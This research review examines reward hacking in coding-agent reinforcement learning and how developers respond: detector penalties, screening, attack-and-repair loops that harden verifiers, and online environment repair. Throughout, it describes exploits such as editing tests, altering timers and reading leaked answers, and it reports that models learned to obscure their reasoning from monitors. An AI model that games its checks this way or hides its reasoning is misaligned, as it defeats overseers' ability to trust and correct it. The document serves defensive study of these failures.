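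A disposition to cheat on tests may also lead to other kinds of misbehavior. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models scored worse on evaluations of general misalignment once they had begun to reward hack, while models that never learned to hack showed no such change. Repairing one task removes one source of reward for the tendency, but the model may still act on it elsewhere. The developer then needs a response that changes the model's behavior more broadly, such as latent adversarial training or rewarding honest self-reports, or must restrict or withhold the model. Another option is to reword the training task so that it permits the behavior. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this in four settings by explicitly requesting the behavior, and the model learned less of it.

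### Four questions about a response

Even a response that fits the cause can teach concealment. Four questions help to find out whether it might:

1. With the act held fixed, does looking innocent earn more?
2. Do undetected variants of the act keep their payoff?
3. Will the detector's results steer the choice between runs or the next training recipe?
4. Does the model learn how the detector judges it?

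Lu and colleagues give a precise version of the first question. They divide a coding episode into the executable code and the wording around it, meaning the reasoning and the comments. If the code stays fixed, the verifier's reward R is the same whatever the wording. A penalty changes the reward to R × (1 − flag), which makes it depend on the wording:

gradient of expected reward = −R × gradient of the probability of a flag.

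When the exploit earns a reward (R > 0), training therefore favors wording that the detector is less likely to flag. Without the penalty, this gradient is zero. This result describes the average effect of wording when the code doesn't change, so it doesn't guarantee candid reasoning over a whole run. Wong and colleagues cite work suggesting that even detectors that read only outputs can lead models to obscure their reasoning.

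To answer this question, a developer has to inspect the training software as well as the plan. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* counts at least two independent incidents in which Anthropic accidentally exposed a model's chain of thought (CoT) to the oversight signal. OpenAI reported a similar accident involving a grader used in 1.5% of the episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains why even this limited exposure might matter. If the grader lowered the reward only in the rare episodes where the model reasoned about misaligned goals, the model could learn to leave those goals out of its CoT, and its score on a general test of CoT readability might not change. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they thought this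 unlikely.

A separate question is whether undetected variants of the misbehavior are still rewarded, since the model can switch to a different act instead of describing the same one differently. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* models the extreme case of scheming, where the model secretly works against the developer. Suppose training would produce an aligned model 60% of the time, a schemer that the detector catches 30% of the time, and a schemer that it misses 10% of the time. If training removes the caught schemers and has no other effect, the chance of an aligned model rises from 60% to 86%, but the chance of an undetected schemer also rises, from 10% to 14%. On these assumptions, the post concludes that developers should almost never train against such a detector. It then adds a term for generalisation, since penalising the caught cases might also make the others less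 likely, but the arithmetic doesn't determine how large that effect is.

A developer can keep the detector out of the reward and still use its results to pick the best of several runs or adjust the settings of the next one. This puts far less pressure on the model than a penalty would, as *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues, but the detector no longer counts as held out. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that what developers leave out of training determines how well they can measure alignment afterwards.

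If the detector's errors follow a pattern, the model can learn how the detector judges it from differences in reward between similar episodes, without reading the detector's instructions. A penalty that grows with the detector's score gives the model more information than a yes-or-no penalty, and Wong and colleagues class screening as a weaker signal still. Information can also leak outside the reward. Zheng and colleagues warn that logs and feedback released after one attempt can shape later ones, so a developer should check what the agent can read as well as how its reward is calculated.

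### Applying the questions to a penalty and to screening

If the two exploits in the earlier group of two honest failures, one flagged exploit and one missed exploit run the same code, they would have the same advantage without a detector. A penalty gives the missed exploit +1.73 and the flagged one −0.58, so escaping the flag raises the advantage by 2.31. The penalty therefore rewards a change of wording that escapes the flag, unless the detector looks only at what the code does when it runs. Even then, the verifier gives full reward to any exploit the detector misses. The detector's results shape every update, and each flag gives the model more evidence of what the detector catches. An ordinary penalty therefore gets the worrying answer to all four questions, which is consistent with the evasion described in the previous section.

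Screening gives the missed exploit an advantage of +1.41 and leaves the flagged one out of the update. Escaping the flag therefore still raises an exploit's advantage by 1.41, about 60% as much as under the penalty. Undetected variants are still rewarded, and they are the only successful exploits left in the batch. The detector also still steers the run, because it helps choose the training data. Screening mainly improves what the model learns about the detector, since no update pushes the model away from flagged episodes. These answers fit the earlier results for probe screening, which ended representation drift but not hacking.

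A worrying answer shows where there is pressure to hide misbehavior, but it doesn't establish how strong that pressure is or whether the model will find a way to conceal the behavior. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively argues that developers should be more open to training on imperfect measures of good behavior because this can help produce good behavior, while accepting that it also partly optimizes for hidden misbehavior. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much more honest such training makes the model, and whether the developer has another detector to check the result.

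By 2025, researchers had proposed many other responses, most of them untested. They included asking the model after an episode whether it had cheated, and limiting how much it explores so that it finds fewer exploits. Another was to train a fresh model to imitate only the honest episodes of a model that had learned to cheat, though the tendency to cheat might still carry over.

One proposal was designed to keep the detector effective. When the detector flags an action, the model gets a chance to correct it, and training applies only to the correction. The original action gets no direct training signal, so the detector should keep flagging such actions about as often as before. If the flags became rarer, the developer would know that training had also changed the original behavior. The correction still gets a higher reward when it passes the detector, so the model could learn to hide misbehavior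 there, as it could in any other penalised output.

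## Closing loopholes before training starts or resumes

When a detector's flag reveals a loophole in a task, the developer can fix the task and leave the detector out of the reward. Once the verifier rejects an exploit, the exploit earns no reward, whether or not a detector would have flagged it. Developers can fix tasks before the first run, or stop a run, fix its environments and start again.

### Repairing one environment

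The developer first reproduces the exploit in a fresh copy of the environment and checks that it is a real exploit, because a model told to cheat sometimes solves the task instead. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote patches meant to pass the tests without fixing the problem. When it had not seen the reference solution, 91 of its patches passed, and 28 of those matched the reference solution except for spacing and comments.

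The next step is to find the flaw. The tests may check too little, the agent may be able to read files that contain the answer, or the submission may be able to interfere with the scoring. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of interference in KernelBench, a benchmark in which models write fast programs for graphics processors. The verifier measured speed with a timer that the submitted program could alter, so a slow program could appear infinitely fast. One remedy is to run the timer in a separate process that the program can't reach.

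After a loophole is fixed, the exploit has to fail and the reference solution still has to pass. Model-written fixes often fail the second requirement. In the same audit of coding environments, 65 of the 105 model-written tests that gave a clear result on the reference solution rejected it, sometimes for reasons as simple as a wrong import path. In a run without this check, a language model judged that 7 of 8 tasks had been repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. Requiring every new test to pass on the reference solution and fail on the wrong patch still produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in one public training set. So the standard is achievable, but a developer shouldn't rely on a model's judgment that a repair works.

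A patch can accept the reference solution and still reject other correct solutions. Zhong and colleagues checked their KernelBench repairs against the reference alone. The patched verifier blocked a standard function for loading custom code, but the check missed this because the reference did not use that function. The verifier then rejected every honest submission from two stronger models. A developer therefore needs to test each patch against several correct solutions that work in different ways.

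The last step is to look for the same flaw in similar tasks. Zhong and colleagues repaired 100 KernelBench tasks that share one verifier design, so they kept the fixes in a common pool. The final verifier for the first task contained fixes from 13 other tasks and none from the first task itself.

### How common the flaws are

The share of tasks found to be flawed depends on how much the attacker can see. The audit's figure of 57.8% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, reported earlier, came from an attacker that saw part of the reference solution. Without the reference, the figure was 32.0%. A model in training doesn't see the reference either, though it gets far more attempts at each task.

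Zhong and colleagues had three frontier models try to cheat on 1,968 computer terminal tasks without seeing the verifier. The models succeeded on 323 of them, or 16%. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, a later paper by an overlapping team, reports 409 of 1,860, or 22%. For Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used set of 89 tasks, the count rises from 13 in the first paper to 47 in the later one. Both papers report the same 3,632 successful exploits, so the gap seems to come from different ways of counting environments. At either rate, a training set of thousands of tasks will contain hundreds with exploitable flaws.

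Repaired benchmarks still have loopholes. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro V2 spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. The coding audit then attacked 100 of the remaining tasks, first with the tests hidden from the attacker and then with them visible, and found exploits in 23. It also found exploits in 9 of 112 tasks in DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, but in only 2 of 62 in Terminal-Bench 4.1, both of which required the attacker to have read the verifier. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) builds on Terminal Bench 2.1, whose maintainers revised 28 of the 89 tasks after community review. The coding audit found four wrong solutions that the previous version accepted, and the revision fixed none of the loopholes that let them pass.

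Models that aren't trying to cheat exploit these flaws much less often. Among 1,344 passing patches from leading models on the DeepSWE leaderboard, the audit confirmed that at least 12 were wrong. But the earlier training runs showed that reinforcement learning can raise such a rate quickly, so before training, the number of open loopholes matters more than the low starting rate suggests.

Attacks also miss some flaws that an easier method can find. For scientific tasks, the audit corrupted the reference's output, for instance by rescaling it or shuffling its rows, and ran the result through the verifier. Five of 40 verifiers accepted a clearly wrong output, and none of the audit's attacks had exploited any of those five.

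### Loops of attack and repair

Repairing one exploit often leaves others open in the same task, so Zhong and colleagues automated finding and patching them. A "hacker" model tries to pass the verifier without doing the task. If it succeeds, a "fixer" model patches the verifier, and a "solver" then attempts the task honestly. The patch stays only if the solver passes. The hacker then attacks the patched version, and the loop ends when the hacker fails three times in a row or after ten rounds.

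The hacker can read the verifier's code, which a model in training normally can't, so a weak model can find flaws that a stronger one might otherwise find later. Gemini 3 Flash did all the hacking and fixing, and the researchers tested the patched verifiers with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. On KernelBench, with the reference solution standing in for the solver, Gemini 3.1 Pro's hacking success rate fell from 76% to 0% when it devised its own attacks, and from 62% to 0% when it followed exploits published by other teams.

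Those zeros come from the version in which the fixer had relaxed the checks that were rejecting honest work. After five rounds, relaxing those checks raised the success of unaided attacks from 0% to 61%, so the overly strict checks had been blocking most of these attacks. From the eighth round on, the remaining defenses were enough without them. Zhong and colleagues measured this on only one task, though the other tasks in the set use the same verifier.

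Terminal Bench was harder because its tasks have less in common. Across 77 tasks, the success rate of unaided attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 39% to 17%, but the rate for attacks based on exploits people had found fell only from 50% to 39%. The pass rate for honest attempts also fell, from 76% to 65%. Some of the new checks had narrowed what counted as a solution.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* addresses that loss. Before the loop starts, its software moves the verifier into a separate workspace and copies over only the files that the task is supposed to produce. The fixer can change both the tests and the list of files to copy. Each patch then has to pass a review for weakened or altered requirements, a replay of stored correct solutions, and a fresh attempt by a solver that hasn't seen those solutions. In one case, the fresh attempt showed that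 a patch had left out a file that a valid new solution needed, even though all 11 stored solutions had passed.

GPT-5.6 Luna hardened 102 Terminal Bench tasks this way, and Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, attacked them. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| State of the environments | Honest attempts | Unaided attacks | Attacks from published exploits | Attacks by a model that reads the verifier |
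|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Separate verifier only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Separate verifier and one repair | 93.8% | 24.5% | 15.4% | 83.3% |
| Separate verifier and 15 rounds of the loop | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |
| The same loop without the three checks on patches | 71.2% | 7.5% | 4.9% | 57.5% |

Separating the verifier is the obvious place to start, because it is a one-time change and did more against published exploits than all the later changes. The single repair used up to 15 exploits collected in advance, but twice as many unaided attacks succeeded after it as after the loop. Most of the loop's benefit against unaided attacks came early. Their success rate was 18.3% after two rounds and 13.1% after five, and ten more rounds lowered it by only one more percentage point. The loop was still making progress against a model that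 could read the verifier when the rounds ended.

The remaining successful unaided attacks were concentrated in 18 of the 102 tasks, where about two in three attempts succeeded. A developer who can identify such tasks can leave them out of training. The results were worse on SETA, a large collection of automatically generated tasks that resembles training data more closely. There, the success rate of unaided attacks by Opus 5 fell from 90.1% to 35.1%, and at least one of three attempts still succeeded on half of the 155 tasks.

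*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) pairs an agent that attacks benchmarks with a coding agent that repairs them. On benchmarks that were already well designed, three rounds brought the hack rate close to zero. The loop also stops when the remaining flaws can't be patched without redesigning the benchmark.

### What developers report

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on a family of large models, describes a similar process before training. The developers removed build logs, leftover patches and compiled files that could reveal a solution, deleted version history from after the task's starting point, and blocked network access to published fixes. A dedicated agent then searched for remaining exploits and found many that the team had never seen in training. The team kept repairing the environments and rerunning the agent until it found no working exploit in any of them.

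The team kept auditing episodes during training in case the model found a loophole the agent had missed. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of episodes in the final runs. This low rate can't be credited to repairs alone, because a grader also gave confirmed hacks zero reward on many coding tasks, and earlier training had included examples of the model correcting its own shortcuts. The rate also includes only detected hacks, in a run where the model could lose its reward if a hack was detected. If the rate applies to the full batch of about 25,000 episodes, 2% would still be about 500 hacks per step.

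In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models removed later version history from coding environments, along with network access where a task didn't need it. An agent working in these environments passed the tests in 60.0% of its episodes on average. The team then measured the pass rate of episodes containing each kind of suspect behavior.

| Suspect behavior | Share of episodes | Pass rate of those episodes |
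|---|---|---|
| Searching the repository's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Tampering with the scoring software | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Tailoring the patch to the evaluator | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Retrieving a stored solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Looking up the fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |

The Qwen team takes the below-average pass rates as a sign that hardening reduced the advantage of known loopholes. That is plausible, but an agent may also tamper more on tasks it can't solve, which would lower the pass rate even if the tampering worked. The table has no figures from before the hardening for comparison. The two behaviors with above-average rates are both ways of finding an existing answer. The team argues that repairs made in advance can't fully eliminate these behaviors, which depend on how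 the model searches for information.

The team therefore added a detector that reads commands, network access and edited files, and penalised the episodes it flagged. On three versions of SWE-bench, the average share of episodes that passed but were flagged fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, while the share that passed without a flag rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. Because the same detector supplied both the penalty and the measurement, these figures alone can't rule out that the model switched to shortcuts the detector misses. Some evidence against this is that reviewers regularly checked new episodes for unfamiliar shortcuts, and that the total pass rate fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, as one would expect if the model had stopped passing some tasks by cheating.

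### Whether repair avoids selecting for concealment

Repair does best on the first of the four questions about a response, because if the verifier checks only what the code does, the model can't earn reward by changing its wording. This advantage disappears if the patch is a language model that reads the transcript and withholds reward, since that amounts to a penalty.

Repair does less well on the second question because it removes the reward only from exploits that somebody has found. In the earlier group of two honest failures and two exploits, closing the loophole behind one exploit leaves the other with an advantage of +1.73, the same as a missed exploit gets under a penalty.

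It then matters how the developer found the loopholes. Suppose a set of environments contains ten kinds of exploit, and the detector recognizes eight. If the developer uses the detector's flags to find and close those eight, any hacking that continues will use the other two. The detector's recall on it will be zero, although the model hasn't learned to hide anything. Baker and colleagues warned about this slight pressure, which looks the same as learned concealment if the developer checks only the flag rate. It is easier to deal with, though, because nothing has pushed the model's reasoning or activations to change, and another detector may still recognize the behavior.

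Developers can reduce this effect by searching for loopholes without the detector, using attacking agents, corrupted outputs and comparisons with reference solutions. The loopholes that remain will then be the ones that were hard to find, which are not necessarily the ones the detector misses. Even a test built to measure hacking can miss some exploits. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* plants known loopholes so that it can count exploits reliably, but it records an agent that uses an unplanted loophole as not hacking.

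The evidence for all this is indirect, because the hardening experiments measured how often a model succeeded at cheating when told to cheat. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* leaves the effect on reinforcement learning to future work.

### Whether patching can keep up

A more basic objection is that patching won't keep up in the long run. As models become more capable and tasks get longer, there are more possible exploits and models get better at finding them, while people still close them one at a time. *The Verification Horizon* makes a similar argument and calls reward hacking an inevitable result of continued optimization towards an imperfect objective. The newer Claude model's greater success in the coding audit also supports this objection.

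The defense could grow too, if models search for loopholes and patch them. Zhong and colleagues argue that a hacker model of the same generation as the model in training is likely to think of the same exploits, because the two have similar training data and abilities. Unlike the model in training, the defender can also read the verifier and keep a record of every exploit found so far. Weaker models have built defenses that held up fairly well against stronger ones, which is evidence for this view.

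It isn't decisive, however. Zhong and colleagues didn't test whether a model under heavy training pressure finds the same exploits as one that is simply told to cheat. Over thousands of rewarded and unrewarded attempts, a model also learns something about what its verifier checks, so the relevant success rate may lie between 12.1% for unaided attacks and 63.1% for a model that reads the verifier. More computing power helps the fixer write patches, but it doesn't provide information about which solutions the developer would have accepted.

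For now, many of the loopholes are ordinary housekeeping failures, such as the leftover patches, build logs and later version history that Xiaomi lists. Fixing them is worthwhile even if patching eventually reaches a limit. The objection is a better argument against hardening the environments only once than against hardening them at all. The Qwen team concludes that verifiers have to keep changing along with the model, which means continuing the repairs during training.

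### Where repair has little to offer

Some tasks leave no trace that a verifier could check. Zhong and colleagues mention one that asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. The result looks the same as an ordinary deletion inside the container where the verifier runs, so no new test can tell the two apart. In other cases, it is hard to decide what to accept. One scientific verifier in the coding audit passed a map whose values were all 1.34 times too large, and the audit left the verifier unrepaired because someone who knows the field has to decide how much error is reasonable.

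Closing loopholes helps least when the reward comes from human or model judgement, because the flaw is then in the judgement itself. The Qwen team trained models to build web pages and scored the pages with judges that saw screenshots and sometimes the code. The models learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code. A new judge that clicked through the finished page in a browser kept the code length stable and led to better results on test tasks.

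That fixed one exploit, but such a repair is hard to confirm the way a developer can confirm a fix to code, because there is no single correct web page to run through the judge. People's preferences are a poor substitute. The team's earlier judges, which scored pages against a detailed checklist, ranked eight models in nearly the same order as human raters, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.91, but agreed with the raters on only 34 to 41% of individual comparisons between two pages.

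## Repairing tasks while training continues

During training, the model may find loopholes that nobody found beforehand. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that Xiaomi's developers repaired environments throughout the run but also gave confirmed hacks zero reward, so the results don't separate the effects of the two. Lu and colleagues on Tencent's Hunyuan team tested repairs and penalties separately. Their method, online environment repair, leaves the flagged episode's reward unchanged and patches the task, usually before the model sees it again.

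### The testbed

The tasks come from CATCH, a testbed that another team released in 2026 for studying reward hacking in coding. CATCH provides programming problems set in software repositories, 8,000 demonstrations of honest work and 3,000 of reward hacking. That team had already found that a penalty on the chain of thought stopped working partway through training, and that two methods that restrict how training changes the model made it worse at coding.

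CATCH's repositories share one layout, so a single patch could have secured every task. Lu and colleagues therefore built 256 training tasks in eight families of 32, and gave each family a different weakness. For example, the model could edit the tests in one family and read a file of expected answers in another. Qwen3-4B learned from both sets of demonstrations before its 160 steps of reinforcement learning. Each step used 16 attempts at each of 16 tasks, so each task came up about once every 16 steps.

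A separate auditor checked the submitted code against the ground truth. An episode counted as a reward hack if it passed the environment's tests but failed the audit. Except in one comparison run, neither training nor repair used the auditor's verdicts, so the researchers could also measure hacking that the detector missed.

### From exploit to patch

Each training step follows the same sequence:

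1. The verifier scores every episode, and training uses the scores unchanged, even for exploits.
2. The detector examines the episodes that passed, using only evidence from execution, such as edits to protected files or reads of leaked data.
3. A flag puts the task in a repair queue, along with the exploit and the evidence. Passing solutions without a flag go into a store of presumably honest solutions.
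4. A repair agent, the larger model Qwen3-32B, proposes a patch. It can choose from seven kinds of change, such as making the tests read-only, moving answer files out of reach or adding test cases.
5. The patch has to pass three gates. The specification gate requires the task description, function signatures and existing assertions to stay intact. The exploit gate requires the exploit to fail when the software reruns it. The solution gate requires the reference solution and the stored solutions to pass. The agent gets up to three tries.
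6. The patched version replaces the old one at the next step, or after a set delay.

In the main version of the method, the software also copies structural changes, such as read-only tests, to similar tasks. A copied change must pass the specification and solution gates but not the exploit gate, because the new task may not have a recorded exploit yet. With copying, 11 patches written for particular tasks and 341 copied ones secured all 256 tasks. Without it, the agent wrote 82 patches and covered 81 tasks.

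*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* provides independent evidence that a repair needs both the exploit gate and the solution gate. After the software discarded tests that rejected the reference solution, a language-model judge still often overrated the remaining tests. Of the judge's claims that a test blocked an exploit, 42 could be checked by execution, and in 16 of those cases the exploit still passed. The audit also describes a bookkeeping error that made the repair agent work from the wrong text for 19 of 20 exploits without triggering an alarm. The exploit gate therefore has to rerun the exact episode that caused the flag.

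Lu and colleagues deliberately exclude the chain of thought from the detector's input. If a judge read the reasoning and triggered repairs, those repairs would tend to come sooner when the model had described the exploit candidly. Exploits with less candid reasoning would earn reward for longer, so training would favor less candid reasoning, though less directly than if detected exploits were penalized.

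### Why disguise earns nothing at the step of detection

The paper's first proposition is that the model gains nothing by disguising an exploit in words at the step when the detector flags it. The verifier gives the same code the same reward, however the model explains it. The probabilities of all possible explanations add up to one, so training can make one more likely only by making others less likely. When the rewards are equal, these changes cancel out on average.

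A penalty from a judge that reads the explanation can make a misleading explanation earn more reward than a candid one. For example, an exploit might earn 1 if the judge misses it and 0 if the judge flags it. If the judge flags it 90% of the time when the explanation is candid but 10% of the time when it is misleading, the candid version earns 0.1 on average and the misleading version earns 0.9, whereas both earn 1 under online repair.

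The proposition also covers the period after the patch, when the exploit earns zero and so has a negative advantage in any group that contains a valid solution. With one valid solution among four attempts, that advantage is −0.58. If no attempt is valid, every reward is zero and training pushes neither towards nor away from the exploit.

Repairing a task gives the model no direct reason to disguise its wording, but it can still affect the reasoning. The same parameters produce both the reasoning and the code, so an update that favors certain code can also change the reasoning. A penalty based only on execution likewise gives no direct reason for disguise, because it doesn't depend on the explanation.

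More importantly, the proposition doesn't cover exploits that the detector misses. Those exploits keep earning reward, as they do when a developer repairs tasks before training, so the detector still influences which exploits remain.

A good patch closes the loophole for every exploit that depends on it, including versions the detector would have missed. The model then has to find another loophole to keep its reward. A penalty affects only the episodes the detector flags, so the model may only need to find a version of the same exploit that the detector misses.

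### How the gates handle false flags

Because the reward stays unchanged, an honest solution isn't penalized when the detector flags it by mistake. The flag still starts a repair, but by the second proposition, the repair should fail. The exploit gate accepts only a patch that makes the flagged solution fail, while the solution gate accepts only one that lets the reference solution pass. If both solutions are correct and behave alike on the tests, no patch can meet both conditions, so the agent uses up its tries and the task stays as it was.

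The training results matched this prediction. In the two main repair runs, the model produced 29,709 valid passing solutions. These led to 448 mistaken repair jobs, and the gates rejected every resulting patch. Lu and colleagues report that no honest solution lost reward and no environment broke.

The argument assumes that all correct solutions behave alike on the tests, which isn't always true. The KernelBench patch from the previous section, which accepted the reference but rejected other honest programs, could have passed both gates. The store of honest solutions reduces this risk as it fills with different approaches, but it accepts any passing solution that the detector didn't flag. If a missed exploit entered the store, the solution gate would reject any patch that stopped the exploit from passing, and the loophole would stay open.

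One version of the method had no reference solutions and relied entirely on the store. It kept cumulative hacking at 0.07% and solved nearly as many test problems as the main version, so contamination of the store can't have been a serious problem in this experiment. Contamination could matter more with a weaker detector.

### Repair compared with penalties and screening

After training, the researchers gave each model eight attempts at each of 120 new tasks whose loopholes were still open. Pass@8 is the share of these tasks that at least one attempt really solved, and it was 24.2% before reinforcement learning. Cumulative hacking is the share of all 40,960 training episodes that were reward hacks.

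| Response | Cumulative hacking in training | Hacking on new tasks | Pass@8 on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 83.0% | 21.7% |
| Penalty from a judge that reads the reasoning | 39.55% | 86.9% | 24.2% |
| Penalty from a judge that reads only the code | 0.25% | 0.0% | 39.2% |
| Penalty from the execution-based detector | 0.14% | 0.0% | 38.3% |
| Removing tasks with a flagged episode | 44.6% | 89.4% | 21.7% |
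| Leaving flagged episodes out of the update | 0.23% | 0.1% | 40.0% |
| Repair without copying | 0.30% | 0.2% | 44.2% |
| Repair with copying | 0.06% | 0.0% | 46.7% |

The reasoning-based penalty led to more hacking than no response at all. Hacking began rising sharply at step 67, five steps earlier than in the run without a countermeasure, and the judge's recall then fell below 1%. The share of passing episodes whose code matched the preceding reasoning fell from 96.8% to 32.2%. In the two main repair runs, reasoning and code agreed in more than 99.9% of cases throughout. Explicit admissions of tampering were less than a quarter as common as in the run without a penalty. The judge recognized many more of the exploits when the researchers removed the comments from the code, so the comments were part of the reason it had missed them.

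This is good evidence that a penalty on readable text can select for concealment. It is much weaker evidence that repair works better than penalties in general, because the execution-based penalty also nearly eliminated hacking. The gap between 0.14% and 0.06% is about 33 episodes out of 40,960. Repair without copying allowed slightly more hacking than the execution-based penalty, as expected, since exploits keep their reward until a patch arrives.

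The larger difference was in capability. The model trained with repair and copying solved 56 of the 120 new tasks, compared with 46 for the model trained with the execution-based penalty. Lu and colleagues attribute the penalty's shortfall to false flags, which denied the reward to more than ten valid solutions for every real hack. The detector reran each program in a clean environment with an eight-second limit, while the verifier allowed 30 seconds for the full test suite. A correct but slow program could pass the tests and still get no reward. A longer limit might have closed part of the gap, but the researchers didn't test one.

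Leaving flagged episodes out avoids punishing slow solutions, and the model trained this way solved 48 tasks. But excluding them left 18.2% of groups with no differences in reward to learn from, mostly because exploits had crowded out other successes on hard tasks. Screening worked far better here than in the experiments by Wong and colleagues, probably because this detector caught nearly all the exploits available in the training tasks.

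Removing whole tasks failed badly. A single flag among 16 attempts was enough to remove a task, so even rare false flags could remove many tasks over time. If the detector flags 1.5% of valid solutions, a task with 16 valid solutions has about a 21% chance of removal each time it comes up. By step 55 the rule had removed 251 of the 256 tasks, and hacking rose sharply two steps later. The model also received the full reward for each exploit before the task was removed.

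A developer can remove only the tasks that someone has confirmed are broken, which is less likely to empty the training set than automatically removing any task after a single flag. Anthropic wrote in an assessment of its 2026 cybersecurity incidents that it had renewed its efforts to fix and remove environments that encourage misaligned behavior.

Repair's capability advantage also depended on the test. On 64 easier tasks with two kinds of loophole absent from training, the model trained with the execution-based penalty solved the task in 51.4% of single attempts, compared with 53.1% for screening and 54.1% for the main version of repair. None of these three models ever hacked. The penalty based only on code also reached 54.1%. Repair's clearest gains were therefore on the harder tasks, where honest solutions are scarce and each lost reward matters more.

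### Repairing before training or during it

To test whether timing mattered, Lu and colleagues repaired some environments only before training. Without copying, this fixed just nine of the 256 tasks, because the search found only exploits available to the initial model. Hacking then rose much as it did without any repairs, and the rate over the whole run was 37.2%.

With copying, six direct repairs made before training spread to 192 tasks, and cumulative hacking fell to 0.05%, slightly below the rate in the main online version. The other 64 tasks stayed exploitable, but hacking never became common on them. The researchers suggest that repairing three-quarters of the tasks kept hacking from spreading to the rest. Pass@8 was 41.7%, five percentage points below online repair with copying.

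Most of the reduction in hacking therefore didn't require repairs during training. The comparison may also understate how much repairs before training can reduce hacking, because it didn't include the repeated attacks by a dedicated hacker model described in the previous section. The case for repairs during training is stronger when a loophole appears only after the model becomes more capable, since no search with the initial model would find it.

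Online repairs can keep hacking low even if they take effect after a delay. With a delay of 20 steps, cumulative hacking was 0.21% and Pass@8 was 45.0%. With a delay of 50 steps, cumulative hacking was only 0.38%, but Pass@8 fell to 39.2%. A task comes up about three more times during the longer delay, and its exploit can earn reward each time. Hacking stayed low with both delays because the repairs took effect before step 72, when hacking began to rise sharply in the run without repairs.

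A developer can't count on that date holding in another run. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied 325 coding runs and defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half the episodes were hacks. Onset varied considerably between runs with identical settings. Using five real runs to predict the median onset of five others with the same settings gave an average error of about 24%. The model's initial rate of hacking wasn't a reliable guide either, as some models that hacked more before training took longer to reach the threshold.

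Changing the order of tasks can delay hacking, which would leave more time to find and check each patch. Deng and colleagues built a simulator that learns from small training runs how hacking spreads between tasks, and used it to choose four task orders that should delay hacking. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four ordinary ones. Hacking began earlier when easy tasks came first than with many of the alternatives, perhaps because the hard tasks then came together at the end, where few honest solutions competed with exploits. More attempts per task could also make hacking start earlier. Nobody has yet combined these schedules with online repair.

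### Exploits that the detector misses

The main experiment provides little evidence about missed exploits, because the execution-based detector covered the weaknesses in all eight families. It also flagged all 731 exploits of the two new kinds of loophole by various models. Those loopholes were new to the models, but both kinds involved reading leaked data, which the detector already traced.

Lu and colleagues tested the harder case on 32 separate, already well-protected tasks. The tests were read-only, ran in their own process and left no answers that the model could access. Their only weakness was that they checked just two or three sample cases, so a program could pass by getting only those cases right. The detector's four standard checks look for tampering and leaked data, and such a program involves neither.

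Over 60 training steps, hacking averaged 22.3% without repairs and 22.15% with online repair based on the standard checks. The repair agent made only one patch because it received almost no signal during training that a repair was needed, though in a separate test it wrote working fixes for 30 of the 32 tasks. The missed exploits kept earning full reward.

The researchers then added a fifth check, which runs a group's passing solutions on five new inputs and compares their answers. When the answers differ, the repair agent writes new test cases and runs the reference solution to get the correct answers. The check led to 88 patches and reduced average hacking to 2.1%. Pass@8 on new tasks was 35.0% with or without the fifth check, so the large reduction in hacking didn't improve the model's coding skill here.

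The fifth check is weakest when every passing solution makes the same mistake, because the solutions then don't disagree. A second test looks for uniform answers that contradict the task description, but it depends on recognizing the contradiction. Exploits that both miss are still rewarded. The agent also needs the reference solution, or another source of correct answers, for its new tests.

### Repair after hacking has spread

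Lu and colleagues also tried to correct a model that had already learned to hack. They took a checkpoint from the run with the reasoning-based penalty, in which 88.3% of training episodes were hacks, and trained it for 80 more steps with online repair and copying. Hacking on the training tasks fell to zero within two steps.

The rescue restored some of the model's ability to solve problems honestly but barely changed its tendency to hack. On the 120 new tasks with open loopholes, the rescued model still hacked in 85.7% of its attempts, compared with 86.9% at the end of the run that had continued with the penalty. On the easier tasks with new kinds of loophole, the rescue lowered hacking from 27.7% to 24.2% and raised the share of attempts that solved the task from 42.4% to 46.9%.

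The definition of a hack helps explain the contrast. An episode counts as a hack only if it passes the environment's tests, so an exploit blocked by a patch counts as an ordinary failure. Two small updates are unlikely to have changed the model much, so the drop to zero probably shows mainly that its old exploits had stopped working. The new tasks still had the old weaknesses, so they showed what the model would do when an exploit could succeed.

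After the repairs, training discourages failed exploits only when other attempts at the same task earn more. A model that has relied on hacking may produce few honest solutions, so in many groups of attempts, none earns more than a failed exploit. Alternatively, the model may have learned to tell repaired tasks from unrepaired ones and stopped trying exploits only where they no longer worked. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a developer who discovers widespread hacking late in a run should consider going back to a checkpoint from before it spread.

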